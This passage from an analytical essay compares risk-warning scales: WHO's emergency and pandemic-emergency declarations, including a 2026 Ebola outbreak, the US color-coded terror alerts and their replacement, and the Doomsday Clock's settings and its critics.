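The emergency committee for mpox, the disease formerly called monkeypox, advised against a PHEIC in June 2022. When it met again on 21 July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one. Opponents noted that few patients were dying and that most cases were among men who have sex with men, who might face stigma. Supporters stressed that the virus was spreading in new ways in many countries and that there was still a chance to stop it. Tedros declared the emergency on 23 July, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support.

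The Director-General was entitled to declare an emergency without the committee's agreement because the committee only advises. Before the first mpox declaration, however, its advice had in practice been decisive, and its reluctance could delay a declaration for months. The committee unanimously supported the second mpox declaration, in August 2024, after a new variant had spread from the DRC to neighboring countries.

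### A higher level instead

When member states amended the IHR in June 2024, they did not adopt the intermediate level. They added one above the PHEIC, the pandemic emergency, which has been in force since 19 September 2025. It must be a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease, and it must meet all four of these conditions:

- The disease has spread widely to and within multiple countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
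- It is exceeding the capacity of health systems in those countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action, involving the whole of government and society.

The old phase 6 required only a weaker version of the first condition. The second and third reintroduce severity but judge it by its consequences, so officials don't have to estimate a death rate. The 2009 influenza would have been a doubtful case, since most hospitals were coping when Chan declared the pandemic. But a "high risk" is enough to meet three of the four conditions, so a Director-General could still declare an emergency based on a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

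Declaring the top level, a pandemic emergency, may also come to trigger the sharing of medical supplies. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, provides for participating manufacturers to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as donations. The arrangement depended on an annex that governments had not yet negotiated. If it works, it would address the unequal access seen in 2009 but also give governments and companies a new commercial interest in when the WHO declares a pandemic emergency.

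### The Ebola declaration of 2026

WHO had its first chance to use the two levels within eight months. On 15 May 2026 the DRC declared an outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the better-known Zaire strain of Ebola. Two days later Tedros declared a PHEIC but determined that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency.

WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) goes through the criteria one at a time. The DRC had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. The eight confirmed cases came from only 13 samples, which suggested a far larger outbreak than anyone had detected. Uganda had confirmed two cases in its capital, Kampala, within 24 hours of each other and with no apparent link, so the disease had already spread internationally. At least four health workers had died with matching symptoms. No approved vaccine or treatment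 existed for this virus, and fighting and displacement in the province of Ituri would make it hard to trace contacts. International coordination, the third criterion, was needed even to find out how big the outbreak was.

In June 2019, the WHO's emergency committee had decided that Ebola did not meet the criteria for a PHEIC, despite more than 2,000 cases and spread to Uganda. The criteria had barely changed since, but Tedros read them differently from that committee and treated uncertainty about the size of the later outbreak as a reason to act.

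Tedros also declared the emergency before convening a committee. In remarks published on 20 May, he called this a first for any Director-General and cited "the need for urgent action" (WHO, 2026). The day before, he told the World Health Assembly that he "did not do this lightly". Article 12 of the IHR allows the Director-General to declare first if the affected governments agree that an emergency exists, and then ask the committee which temporary recommendations to issue. Tedros had consulted the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda. Had either government objected, he would have needed to hear the committee first, so this route depends on governments' cooperation. In 2014, the WHO delayed declaring an emergency in West Africa partly because the governments there were likely to be angry.

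Acting quickly led to one small error. The original statement listed a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the capital of the DRC, but a second test was negative, and the WHO corrected the page the same day. The committee met on 19 May, after the declaration, and agreed with both of Tedros's determinations. This was a weaker check than meeting beforehand, because a committee that disagreed would have had to call for withdrawing a declaration already in force.

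CBS News' *WHO says Ebola not a "pandemic emergency"* quotes the committee's chair, Lucille Blumberg, as saying simply that the situation did not meet the criteria for the higher level. It probably failed the first condition, wide spread to and within multiple countries. An epidemic concentrated in one country can kill thousands without meeting that condition, as long as the risk elsewhere stays limited. The top level still depends heavily on geography, so an emergency at the second-highest level is not necessarily less dangerous.

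Alongside the PHEIC, the WHO used an ordinary graded scale. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) rates the risk as "very high" for the DRC, "high" for Uganda and the region, and "low" for the rest of the world, with separate recommendations for each group of countries. This provides much of what advocates of an intermediate level wanted.

The committee met again on 18 August. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) reports the same result, a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. By 26 August the WHO had counted 5,815 confirmed cases and 2,788 deaths. Uganda, with 20 of the cases and two of the deaths, had completed 42 days of monitoring after its outbreak. The virus had reached six provinces in the DRC.

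After the third meeting, in November, Tedros kept the PHEIC in force. According to Daily Sabah, the outbreak had passed 11,300 infections and 5,500 deaths, making it the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record. Kenya and Nigeria had reported imported cases. On 27 November the WHO updated its recommendations, calling for better security and faster research.

### What the label brought in

A PHEIC has no dedicated fund. By 20 May Tedros had released $3.9 million from the WHO's contingency fund, and larger sums depended on donors. Donors responded quickly at first. Zawya's *African Leaders Mobilise Funding and Regional Response as Ebola Outbreak Escalates* (2026) reports that nine days after the declaration they had pledged or committed nearly $500 million for a plan that needed $319 million. According to Zawya's *African Union High-Level Meeting mobilizes USD 910 million in pledges*, an African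 Union meeting in June raised the pledges to $910 million, by which time the plan needed $518 million.

The largest total, $2.9 billion, came four months after the declaration. Africa CDC's *G20+ Mobilises U.S.$2.9 Billion for Ebola Response* (2026) attributes it to a meeting of foreign ministers that the United States convened in New York on 23 September. By then the DRC had more than 7,700 confirmed cases, which probably moved ministers more than the declaration did. The United States was the largest donor, with $886 million, but it had withdrawn from the WHO, so its contribution is hard to attribute to a WHO declaration.

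Pledges also overstate how much money reached the outbreak. Jean Kaseya, who heads the African Union's public health agency, Africa CDC, said in The Standard's *Ebola watch* that only $700–800 million of the September total was new money. In mid-November he was still asking donors to release about $1.6 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Africa CDC says Ebola outbreak still out of control* (2026). Some health workers had gone unpaid for months and were on strike. Donors had also paid only 60% of the money they promised for mpox by January 2025, five months after the second mpox declaration, as Premium Times' *Africa CDC calls for increased domestic health funding* reports.

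The money that did arrive expanded capacity. A joint statement by the responding agencies, published by allAfrica as *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), lists more than two dozen laboratories, up from two, along with close to 2,000 treatment beds and over 17,000 trained community health workers. Most of the early epicenters were under control. But the DRC was still reporting 400 to 500 new cases a week, and two-thirds of confirmed deaths were occurring outside treatment centers. Kaseya said over 80% of new cases were among people nobody had listed as contacts.

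Governments followed the WHO's advice selectively. In its statement of 17 May, the WHO suggested postponing mass gatherings, and within three days Uganda had postponed its Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract two million people. In the same statement, the WHO advised every country against closing borders or restricting travel, but by 20 May the United States had barred citizens of the DRC, Uganda and Sudan from entering, according to *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat* (Anderson, 2026). The WHO could not enforce either piece of advice, and both governments might have acted the same way without a PHEIC.

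US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the WHO had been "a little late" to identify the outbreak. Tedros replied that the WHO supports countries' surveillance and does not replace it. WHO staff thought the virus had probably been spreading for a couple of months before anyone recognized it. Early symptoms resembled malaria and typhoid, the usual test, designed for the Zaire strain, missed this one, and samples had to travel 1,700 kilometers to a laboratory in Kinshasa.

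Cullinan (2026), in *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’*, reports the view that a declaration is a sign that earlier defenses have failed. The comparison with West Africa supports this view. The WHO declared a PHEIC more than four months after the outbreak became public in 2014, and after two days in 2026. Yet over the first six months, infections and deaths rose about twice as fast in 2026. The WHO had fixed the delay its critics blamed it for in 2014, but the longer delay in 2026 was in detecting the virus.

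## Why did the United States drop its color-coded terror alerts?

The United States introduced its color-coded terror alerts, the Homeland Security Advisory System, on 12 March 2002. Unlike the WHO's pandemic phases, the alerts had no published criteria, according to Defense Media Network's *A New Code*. In nine years the alert never went below the middle of its five levels, and it did not change after August 2006. Officials rarely told the public what the danger was or what to do about it, and in April 2011 they replaced the colors with written warnings that expire.

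### The five levels

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, federal officials issued a series of warnings that people complained were too general. Tom Ridge, who ran the new White House Office of Homeland Security, promised a standard scale. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System*, a briefing for Congress updated in January 2008, gives the scale's official wording and measures for federal agencies, some of which appear here.

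| Color | Name | Risk of terrorist attack | Example of a federal measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Low | Low | Train staff in the system |
| Blue | Guarded | General | Check emergency communications |
| Yellow | Elevated | Significant | Increase surveillance of critical locations |
| Orange | High | High | Restrict access to essential personnel |
| Red | Severe | Severe | Close public and government facilities |

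The top two definitions are circular. "Risk" also covered both the probability of an attack and its gravity, so orange could mean a likely small attack or an unlikely huge one. The American Psychological Association objected within weeks and suggested reporting the two separately. Officials were supposed to consider how credible, corroborated, specific and imminent the information was, and how grave the consequences would be, but the president's directive did not explain how much of each justified an orange alert. This omission was avoidable, since a federal plan from January 2001 had described the intelligence needed for each of its alert levels.

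According to *Homeland Security* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the system was binding on federal civilian agencies and voluntary for states, cities and companies, while military bases were exempt. The attorney general set the alert level until February 2003. After that, the Secretary of Homeland Security set it after consulting a council of cabinet members and agency heads.

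### Every change of level

The system started at yellow. The chronology kept by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) lists the dates and reasons for each change from that level.

| Dates | Level and scope | Days | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–24 September 2002 | Orange, nationwide | 14 | A captured al-Qaeda operative's account of attacks planned for the September 11 anniversary |
| 7–27 February 2003 | Orange, nationwide | 20 | Reports of plans to attack apartment buildings, hotels and other lightly guarded targets |
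| 17 March–16 April 2003 | Orange, nationwide | 30 | Expected retaliation for the invasion of Iraq |
| 20–30 May 2003 | Orange, nationwide | 10 | Bombings in Saudi Arabia and Morocco |
| 21 December 2003–9 January 2004 | Orange, nationwide | 19 | A surge in threat reports around the holidays |
| 1 August–10 November 2004 | Orange, financial firms in New York City, northern New Jersey and Washington | 101 | Unusually specific information about targets |
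| 7 July–12 August 2005 | Orange, mass transit | 36 | Bombings in London |
| From 10 August 2006 | Red, flights from Britain to the United States; orange, other commercial flights | 3 at red | A plot to blow up airliners leaving Britain |

The whole country spent 93 days at orange, all before mid-January 2004. After that, the Department of Homeland Security raised the level only for particular industries, partly because rural communities had found the national alerts confusing and expensive. When the red alert for flights from Britain ended, those flights joined the rest of aviation at orange. The department's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) shows that airlines were still at orange in November 2010, more than four years after the plot that had prompted the alert.

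Officials lowered the early alerts when a dangerous date had passed, such as the September 11 anniversary or the end of the holidays. In 2004 and 2005, DHS instead lowered the level because banks and transit systems had installed better permanent protection. That was a sensible reason, but it meant the color now reflected how exposed the targets were, and nobody had told the public to read it that way.

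The level's accuracy is hard to judge. Schneier (2011), in *Why Terror Alert Codes Never Made Sense*, claims that attacks happened more often at yellow than at orange, and that none happened at red. He gives no counts, and the comparison would prove little anyway, because the country was at yellow on the great majority of days. He explains more convincingly why the level never fell to blue or green. If terrorists had attacked after officials lowered it, people would have blamed DHS for failing to warn them, and officials could avoid that risk by leaving the level at yellow.

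### Why should anyone obey a color?

The most careful criticism came in *Color Bind*, a 2007 article in *International Security* by the political scientists Shapiro and Cohen. They start from the fact that the federal government can't order states, cities or private companies to protect themselves against terrorists, only persuade them. An orange alert therefore works only if it convinces the people who would pay for guards and overtime that the expense is worthwhile. The cost-loss rule applies here too, but the probability of attack that matters is the one the mayor or plant manager believes.

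How far an alert should change that probability depends on the manager's opinion of the people who issue it. By Bayes's rule,

P(attack | alert) = P(alert | attack) × P(attack) / P(alert).

The denominator includes every alert the manager expects, including false ones. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 1% chance of an attack somewhere in the country this month, and that officials would raise the level before 80% of attacks and in 2% of months without an attack. An alert should then raise the manager's estimate from 1% to about 29%. If the manager has come to think that officials raise the level in 20% of months without an attack, the same alert should raise the estimate to only about 4%.

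Even 29% is the chance of an attack somewhere. To get the chance that a particular site is the target, Shapiro and Cohen divide by the number of sites under alert. With a thousand equally likely sites, the manager's own risk is about 0.03%, which would justify only very cheap precautions. If officials had named ten sites, it would be about 3%. (These numbers are invented, but they follow the article's formulas.)

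Officials can persuade people in two ways. They can give specific information, which narrows the range of possible targets, or they can earn enough trust that people act on the alert alone. But specific information may expose an intelligence source, people in places that officials don't name may relax, and terrorists can move to a softer target. The group that bombed Bali in 2002 had first considered the US embassy in Jakarta but found it too well guarded. For these reasons, Shapiro and Cohen prefer building trust.

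Trust, however, tends to wear away, because when an alert frightens off an attacker, the public sees nothing happen, which looks exactly like a false alarm. A terror alert system therefore needs some way to renew people's confidence, but Shapiro and Cohen argue that the designers of the color system assumed people would trust the government.

### What happened at orange

The alerts often gave people no specific information and nothing specific to do. With the orange alert of May 2003, DHS sent out a list of possible targets that included nuclear plants, dams, gas stations, freight trains, bridges, tunnels and banks. One suggestion for businesses was to consider installing caller ID. During the alert that December, officials advised people to travel for the holidays as usual, which left people wondering why they had been warned.

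GAO surveyed federal agencies and states about the three nationwide alerts between March 2003 and January 2004. Only 8 of 25 agencies said DHS had told them anything about the timing of the threat behind the last alert, and 24 said such information would have helped. Sixteen of 24 agencies had learned of at least one change from the news media before DHS told them. The police chief of Portland, Maine, told a Senate committee that he heard the news from CNN eight hours before he received the official notice. DHS also asked three states to protect sites that in some cases had already closed.

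Shapiro and Cohen found that local officials responded less to later alerts. Police in Phoenix worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert but not during later ones. Utah raised its own level for the first orange alert, then stayed at yellow. New Jersey's leaders had once threatened to close the state's borders in a red alert, yet a state security report for 2004–05 mentioned the color system only once, in passing. In polls from around 2003, 73% of respondents could name the current level and 57% thought the system provided useful information, but only 9% had changed their daily routine. By August 2004, 40% suspected that politics at least partly drove changes in the alert level.

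Distrust explains only part of the decline. GAO found that 11 of 15 federal agencies spent less per day on the third alert it studied than on the first, and five of the 11 said this was because they had strengthened their everyday security in the meantime. Some police departments may have responded less for the same reason. DHS's information was also improving, with 22 of 42 states receiving details about threats to particular regions or industries in December 2003, up from nine in March.

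The confusion about tasks is harder to dismiss. In national exercises in 2003 and 2005, participants were unsure what each agency was supposed to do at red, even with a script. One state decided to guard its bankruptcy courts because it thought a red alert would damage the economy and farmers facing foreclosure might attack the courts. A large city planned to evacuate people into a neighboring state without telling that state, which planned to close its highways at red. These cases come from interviews and exercises, so they don't show how common such plans were, but federal officials could not have intended either one.

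### What orange cost

Nobody produced a reliable total for what the alerts cost. In March 2003 the US Conference of Mayors estimated that cities were spending an extra $69.5 million a week. It based this on a survey answered by 145 of its 1,185 member cities, and it neither told them what to count nor checked their answers. A director at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave a larger estimate of $1 billion a week. According to GAO, he divided the money Congress had appropriated for a wartime security operation by the number of weeks the operation lasted. But appropriated money isn't necessarily spent, and some of the measures were related to the war in Iraq. Carafano and Zuckerman (2010), in *The Current Threat Level*, still used the $1 billion estimate when they argued for scrapping the colors.

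By GAO's own, narrower figures, the federal agencies that reported extra costs spent between about $190 and $3.7 million more a day. For 13 agencies that reported costs in both of the spring 2003 alerts, the extra spending was less than 1% of their homeland security funding. States could claim some expenses back. Their claims for those two alerts, which lasted 40 days in all, ranged from $7,900 to about $8 million for state agencies and from $2,800 to about $28 million for localities. The claims leave out training and equipment, and some states were still checking theirs. Nobody could claim for other losses, such as canceled school trips to Washington. When Ridge advised Philadelphia to close a street beside Independence Hall, the mayor refused because of traffic and tourism.

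The burden was therefore small for most federal agencies but could be heavy for a city with a port, a large airport or many landmarks. Such a city had to decide whether to pay for overtime without knowing if it was a target. Under the cost-loss rule, it was often reasonable to do very little.

### DEFCON and the power to give orders

The designers modeled the color system partly on DEFCON, the US military's scale of readiness for war. Schneier wrote in 2003 that military units have specific actions to take whenever the DEFCON level changes, but that the colors were not tied to any. That was slightly unfair, because the colors did come with measures for federal agencies. However, many of these were so general ("take additional protective measures at public events") that an agency still had to work out what to do.

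The DEFCON procedures are secret, so the military's separate scale for terrorist threats is easier to examine. It has five conditions: normal, alpha, bravo, charlie and delta. According to GAO, each condition has mandatory minimum measures for every unit and installation. A regional command sets the condition for its area, and a base commander can add measures to suit local threats. When DHS raised its alert to orange, military commanders reviewed the same intelligence and decided for themselves whether to change their condition.

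The military scale depends on a chain of command, which the color system lacked outside the federal government. France's color-coded Vigipirate plan likewise sets security measures for each level, but Shapiro and Cohen note that the U.S. federal government would need significant new legislation to require such measures of states and cities.

The designers had anticipated part of this problem. They planned to publish the five levels and give agencies and local officials twelve months to say what they would do at each one. The Homeland Security Council would then choose a level based on the actions it wanted them to take. But local officials had more urgent work, and the protocols never appeared. Shapiro and Cohen suspect that everyone expected somebody else to write them.

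Shapiro and Cohen proposed completing the alert system. DHS, states and companies would agree in advance on a list of measures, such as escorts for hazardous shipments or twice as many guards at certain plants, and on what kind of intelligence would justify each. More disruptive measures would require stronger evidence, so a company asked to take an expensive step could infer that the intelligence was serious without seeing it. They suggested starting with the 46 most threatened urban areas and making participation a condition of federal grants. The plan addresses their objections well, but it would have required a lot of negotiation for a system that few people still respected.

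### Who found the colors useful?

The public ridiculed the colors, but some officials who used them found them valuable. Of the 43 states that answered GAO, 42 followed the system, an equivalent of their own, or both. States and agencies reported that the measures they took at orange made employees feel safer, kept staff alert and served as a visible deterrent to attackers. Shapiro and Cohen, who called the system a failure, also credited it with giving federal, state and local planners a common vocabulary.

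A task force appointed by Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security from 2009, came to a similar view. Its chairs were William Webster, a former head of the FBI and the CIA, and Frances Townsend, formerly President George W. Bush's homeland security adviser. Its members included governors, mayors and police chiefs. According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), Townsend said the system had worked "reasonably well" in helping governments, companies and first responders adjust their response, but had done a poor job of communicating useful information credibly to the public.

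The task force's executive summary, republished by Security Debrief, goes further and describes the detailed planning of protective measures as a "significant success". This seems to conflict with Shapiro and Cohen, who found nobody in their research who thought the system effective. The two may have been judging different things, since police departments and companies could have written useful plans for each color even though the alerts carried little information. By 2009 the level had also not changed for three years, so nobody had recently had to use those plans in response to a change.

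Half the task force wanted to keep the colors, which they thought clear, powerful and easy to understand, and half thought the colors had lost too much credibility to save. All agreed that if Napolitano kept the colors, she should reform the system substantially. They recommended cutting the five levels to three, making "guarded" the normal state, aiming alerts at particular places or industries, and explaining to the public afterwards what had happened to the threat.

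The task force's most useful proposal was that any raised level should fall back to "guarded" within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it up. Officials would then no longer have to defend a decision to lower the level.

Even people close to the system had lost track of the alert levels. During the teleconference, council member Harold Schaitberger said he believed New York and Washington had stayed at orange since September 11. Webster replied that most of the country was at yellow and that aviation was at orange. Schaitberger may have been partly right, because New York City set its own level and had been at orange in early 2005 while New York State was at yellow.

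### Written alerts with an end date

Napolitano announced the end of the color-coded alerts on 27 January 2011. Thomas and Ryan (2011) reported in *DHS to Scrap Color Code Terror Alerts by April* that officials said they could by then adjust security without changing the color level. The National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the color-coded alerts in late April, after a 90-day transition.

The new system has two alert levels, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for a more specific one. Each alert is a written notice that gives whatever officials can reveal about the threat and the steps that people or police should take. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Homeland Security scrapping color-coded alert system*, an alert lasts two weeks unless intelligence agencies find reason to extend it. Napolitano wanted to end "cascading alerts that never seem to disappear".

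Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano adopted something close to the task force's time limit on alerts, but not its proposal for a permanent "guarded" level. Under the new system, there is no level at all when there is no alert. This solves the problem that the color system never fell to its lowest levels, because alerts now expire without an official having to announce that the country is safe.

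The new system soon had the opposite problem. *The Problem of Warning* (Grossman 2015), a Stanford thesis completed that May, described it as "silent since its inception" four years earlier, a period that included the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. Officials weren't necessarily too cautious, since they may have known of no threat that was both credible and useful to publicize. But a system that requires a specific threat is little help against attackers nobody has detected.

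In December 2015 DHS added a third type of notice, the bulletin, for general trends that don't amount to a specific threat. The first ran for six months, and DHS issued another when it expired. This brought back something like a standing warning, but with an explanation and an end date. DHS issued a bulletin on 22 June 2025, after American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. It warned of a heightened threat within the United States, including likely low-level cyberattacks by pro-Iranian hackers, and was due to expire three months later.

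## What does the Doomsday Clock measure?

The Doomsday Clock is a picture of a clock set shortly before midnight, which represents a global catastrophe caused by human technology. Each setting records whether a board of experts thinks the world has become more or less dangerous, and the number of minutes or seconds has no fixed meaning. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine and nonprofit organization with roots in the Manhattan Project, has published the Clock since 1947. On 27 January 2026 it set the hands at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. Like the American color-coded terror alerts, the Clock has no published criteria, but it comes from a private body, and no official has to act when the setting changes.

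### Who moves the hands

The Clock's first setting was a graphic design choice. The Bulletin had hired Martyl Langsdorf, an artist married to a Manhattan Project engineer, to design its first magazine cover. She put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye" (quoted in English, 2024, *A history of the Doomsday Clock in 4 minutes*).

In 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, and the Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, changed the drawing to three minutes to midnight, which turned an illustration into a scale. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, Rabinowitch consulted colleagues but was responsible for every change until he died in 1973. The Bulletin's board of directors then took over. Since a reorganization in 2008, a Science and Security Board has set the Clock, in consultation with a Board of Sponsors that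 includes eight Nobel laureates.

The Science and Security Board's members specialize in nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies. Their names are public, whereas the WHO did not publish its advisers' names during the 2009 pandemic. The same people who set the Clock also speak to the media about it and help choose new members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board* page.

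Less is public about how the board decides. It meets twice a year, according to Paste's *The Doomsday Clock Is Stupid*. In *Claiming the Doomsday Clock as a Universal Tool*, Khalid describes attending the November 2022 meeting in Chicago as a doctoral student, when the board chose the setting announced the following January. The board judges whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, explained in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that no computer produces the number. The Bulletin gives its reasons in a long statement, but it publishes no list of indicators and no thresholds for moving the hands.

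### What has moved them

The Bulletin has changed the setting 27 times, 19 toward midnight and eight away from it. These are some of the most important settings. Several of the older ones are also listed in the Los Angeles Times (1996).

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | Langsdorf's design |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | Hydrogen bomb tests |
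| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1981 | 4 minutes | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, harder US nuclear posture |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War, deep cuts in nuclear arsenals |
| 2015 | 3 minutes | Climate change, modernization of nuclear arsenals |
| 2017 | 2½ minutes | Nationalism, Donald Trump's statements on nuclear weapons and climate |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear danger, climate change, misuse of information technology |
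| 2020 | 100 seconds | The same dangers, and leaders' rejection of negotiations and institutions |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | War in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders' failure to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Aggressive great powers, collapsing international agreements |

Many of the Clock's changes followed nuclear tests or arms control treaties, including the Indian tests of 1974 and 1998 and the treaties of 1963, 1972, 1987 and 1991. Tests and treaties happen on known dates, so a board can agree about them more easily than about, say, the reliability of an early-warning radar. The defense analyst Keith Payne said in 2010 that only nuclear tests and formal arms control seemed to affect the Clock, but this overstates the pattern. Regional wars were among the reasons for moving the hands forward in 1968, and revolutions in Eastern Europe were the reason for moving them back in 1990.

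The Clock does sometimes move away from midnight. It went from three minutes to midnight in 1984 to 17 minutes in 1991. Of the 13 changes since then, all but the one in 2010 have been toward midnight.

### Several dangers, one pair of hands

For its first sixty years the Clock was mainly about nuclear war. In 2007 the board formally added climate change and new technologies, including developments in the life sciences.

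This made the setting much harder to interpret. If the risk of nuclear war fell while the climate outlook got worse, the hands might not move, and nobody outside the board would know why, because the board has never published how much weight it gives each danger. The dangers also differ in timescale, since a nuclear war could destroy cities within hours while warming causes damage over decades.

It is also unclear what midnight now means. In 1953 the Bulletin wrote of atomic explosions "from Moscow to Chicago", which is a fairly specific endpoint, but nobody has said what would count as midnight for the climate. In *It's time for the doom-mongers to clock off* (UnHerd, 2020), the science writer Tom Chivers points out that the IPCC's central estimates imply millions of deaths but not extinction. Two board members could agree on every fact about warming and still want different settings because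 they had different endpoints in mind.

The Bulletin reduces this problem by publishing a separate discussion of each danger, which is far more informative than the Clock. Of its concerns about AI, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) is most specific about military use. The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might become part of the systems that inform that decision. The Bulletin's board warned that relying too heavily on "black-box systems" could be dangerous even with a human in charge. It also worried about AI-designed pathogens and disinformation, and criticized the Trump administration for revoking an earlier order on AI safety. The main statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), calls for the United States, Russia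 and China to discuss guidelines for military AI.

In most of these examples, AI makes an older danger worse. Neither text discusses AI systems acting against the people who run them, or people gradually losing influence to AI. The board moved the Clock by four seconds, but it is impossible to tell how many of those seconds, if any, were due to AI.

### Running out of room

Langsdorf's design showed only the last part of the hour. The scale first ran out of room at the safe end in 1991, when the board chose 17 minutes to midnight and the minute hand had to go outside the part of the clock face she had drawn. This was easy to fix by drawing more of the clock, but the scale can't be extended past midnight in the same way.

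Until 2017 the board had always moved the hands by at least a full minute. That year it moved them by 30 seconds, and the World Economic Forum (2017) quotes its explanation that Trump had been president for only a few days and had had little time to act. So the first half-minute move reflected a provisional judgment rather than a shortage of minutes before midnight. But the next five changes were also smaller than a minute, at 30, 20, 10, one and four seconds.

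One could defend the small steps by measuring each as a share of the time remaining. The change from three minutes to two in 1953 removed a third of that time, and the change in 2023 removed a tenth. But the single second in 2025 removed only about 1%, so it was tiny by either measure. The Bulletin told readers to take it as a sign of "extreme danger" because the world was already so close to the precipice. That is a reason to be alarmed by the clock's setting, and the board could have given it without moving the hands.

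The antiwar group World BEYOND War argued in *Doomsday Clock Needs Adjusting* that a one-second move was too small. It suspected the board of hedging to avoid looking foolish if no catastrophe came. Joseph Cirincione, a nuclear policy veteran who admires the Clock, said in 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight* (2026) that so close to midnight "you're afraid the metric loses its power", and asked what a change from 89 seconds to 75 would mean. The reporter asked Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's current president, how close the Clock could get before the metaphor broke down, and she said she hoped never to find out.

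Comparing each year with earlier ones may have contributed to the problem. A board that finds each year slightly worse than the last will keep moving the hands forward, and may never seriously compare the present with 1953. Yet readers will make that comparison, because all the settings are on one scale. The board could adopt a new scale, but a change from 85 seconds to, say, ten minutes would look like a large drop in risk.

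### The missile crisis of 1962

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy later put the chance of all-out war at between one in three and even. The Clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the crisis and did not change until 1963, when it moved to 12 minutes.

In The Brussels Times' *'Real and palpable fear'*, Bronson explained that the Clock did not move for the Cuban Missile Crisis because the crisis had frightened both governments into serious arms control talks by the time the Bulletin met to consider the setting. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) notes that the crisis lasted only a few weeks and was followed by a hotline between the two capitals and the test ban treaty. Chivers, though a critic of the Clock, accepts that the crisis passed too quickly for it to respond. The public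 also learned only much later about the most dangerous moment of the crisis, when a Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked his colleagues out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

This is a good explanation if the Clock measures lasting conditions, such as arsenals, treaties and whether governments are talking. The world of 1963 was probably safer in those respects. But the setting is then a poor guide to the chance of war this month, which many people would expect a clock near midnight to indicate.

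The schedule only partly explains the slow response. Bronson told The Walrus that the board can move the hands at any time, but chose not to when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 because it had already taken the rising tensions into account. The following January, it moved them ten seconds closer to midnight, largely because of the war. Both decisions may have been right, since Russia had made nuclear threats in the meantime. But the board publishes no indicators, so nobody can check whether it counted some of the same danger twice.

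### Critics and defenders

Rühle (2017), in *The Trouble with Doomsday*, makes one of the fullest cases against the Clock. Rühle, a NATO official writing in a personal capacity, doubts that understanding bombs makes a physicist an authority on deterrence. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a 2024 list of the Science and Security Board included specialists in nuclear strategy such as Scott Sagan and Steven Miller. Rühle is more persuasive when he accuses the board of advocacy, arguing that it moved the hands away from midnight in 2010 because it had high hopes for President Obama and wanted to encourage him. The Bulletin's own reasons included a new climate agreement in Copenhagen and talks about further nuclear cuts, so the board was at least partly rewarding promises.

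The Clock's design also favors alarm. Rühle describes how Katherine Pandora, an American professor, asked her students to draw their own doomsday clocks. Many chose nine, ten or eleven o'clock, and resented the physicists' decision to start within the last 15 minutes before midnight. The students thought nuclear weapons were important, but they had more faith in people's ability to cope. *How the Doomsday Clock Could Help Trigger the Armageddon It Warns of* (Scientific American, 2018) adds that time only runs forward, so a clock suggests that disaster is inevitable and encourages fatalism. That is plausible, but the essay offers no evidence that the Clock has this effect on readers.

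One critic of the Clock, the physicist Lawrence Krauss, had chaired the Board of Sponsors. In 2020 he called the Clock a "publicity stunt—and a successful one", according to Walt (2023) in *The ‘Doomsday Clock’ just moved 90 seconds to midnight*. He also called it unscientific and said that policy questions now influenced the setting more than scientific ones.

The Bulletin's defenders accept much of this. In the University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026), Bell calls the Clock "a metaphor for the amount of danger that we're in" and a call to action. Bronson argued in Nextgov's *Shrugging Toward Doomsday* (2018) that it gives ordinary people a way to discuss enormously complicated issues. A metaphor needs no formula, but the Bulletin also makes factual claims, which calling the Clock a metaphor doesn't support. It calls the Clock an "indicator"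 of the world's vulnerability, and in two annual statements before 2017 the board wrote that the probability of global catastrophe was "very high".

Nobody can apply the cost-loss rule to the Clock's setting, because 85 seconds to midnight doesn't correspond to any probability. No recommended action depends on whether the Clock is at 85 seconds or 89.

### Does anyone act on it?

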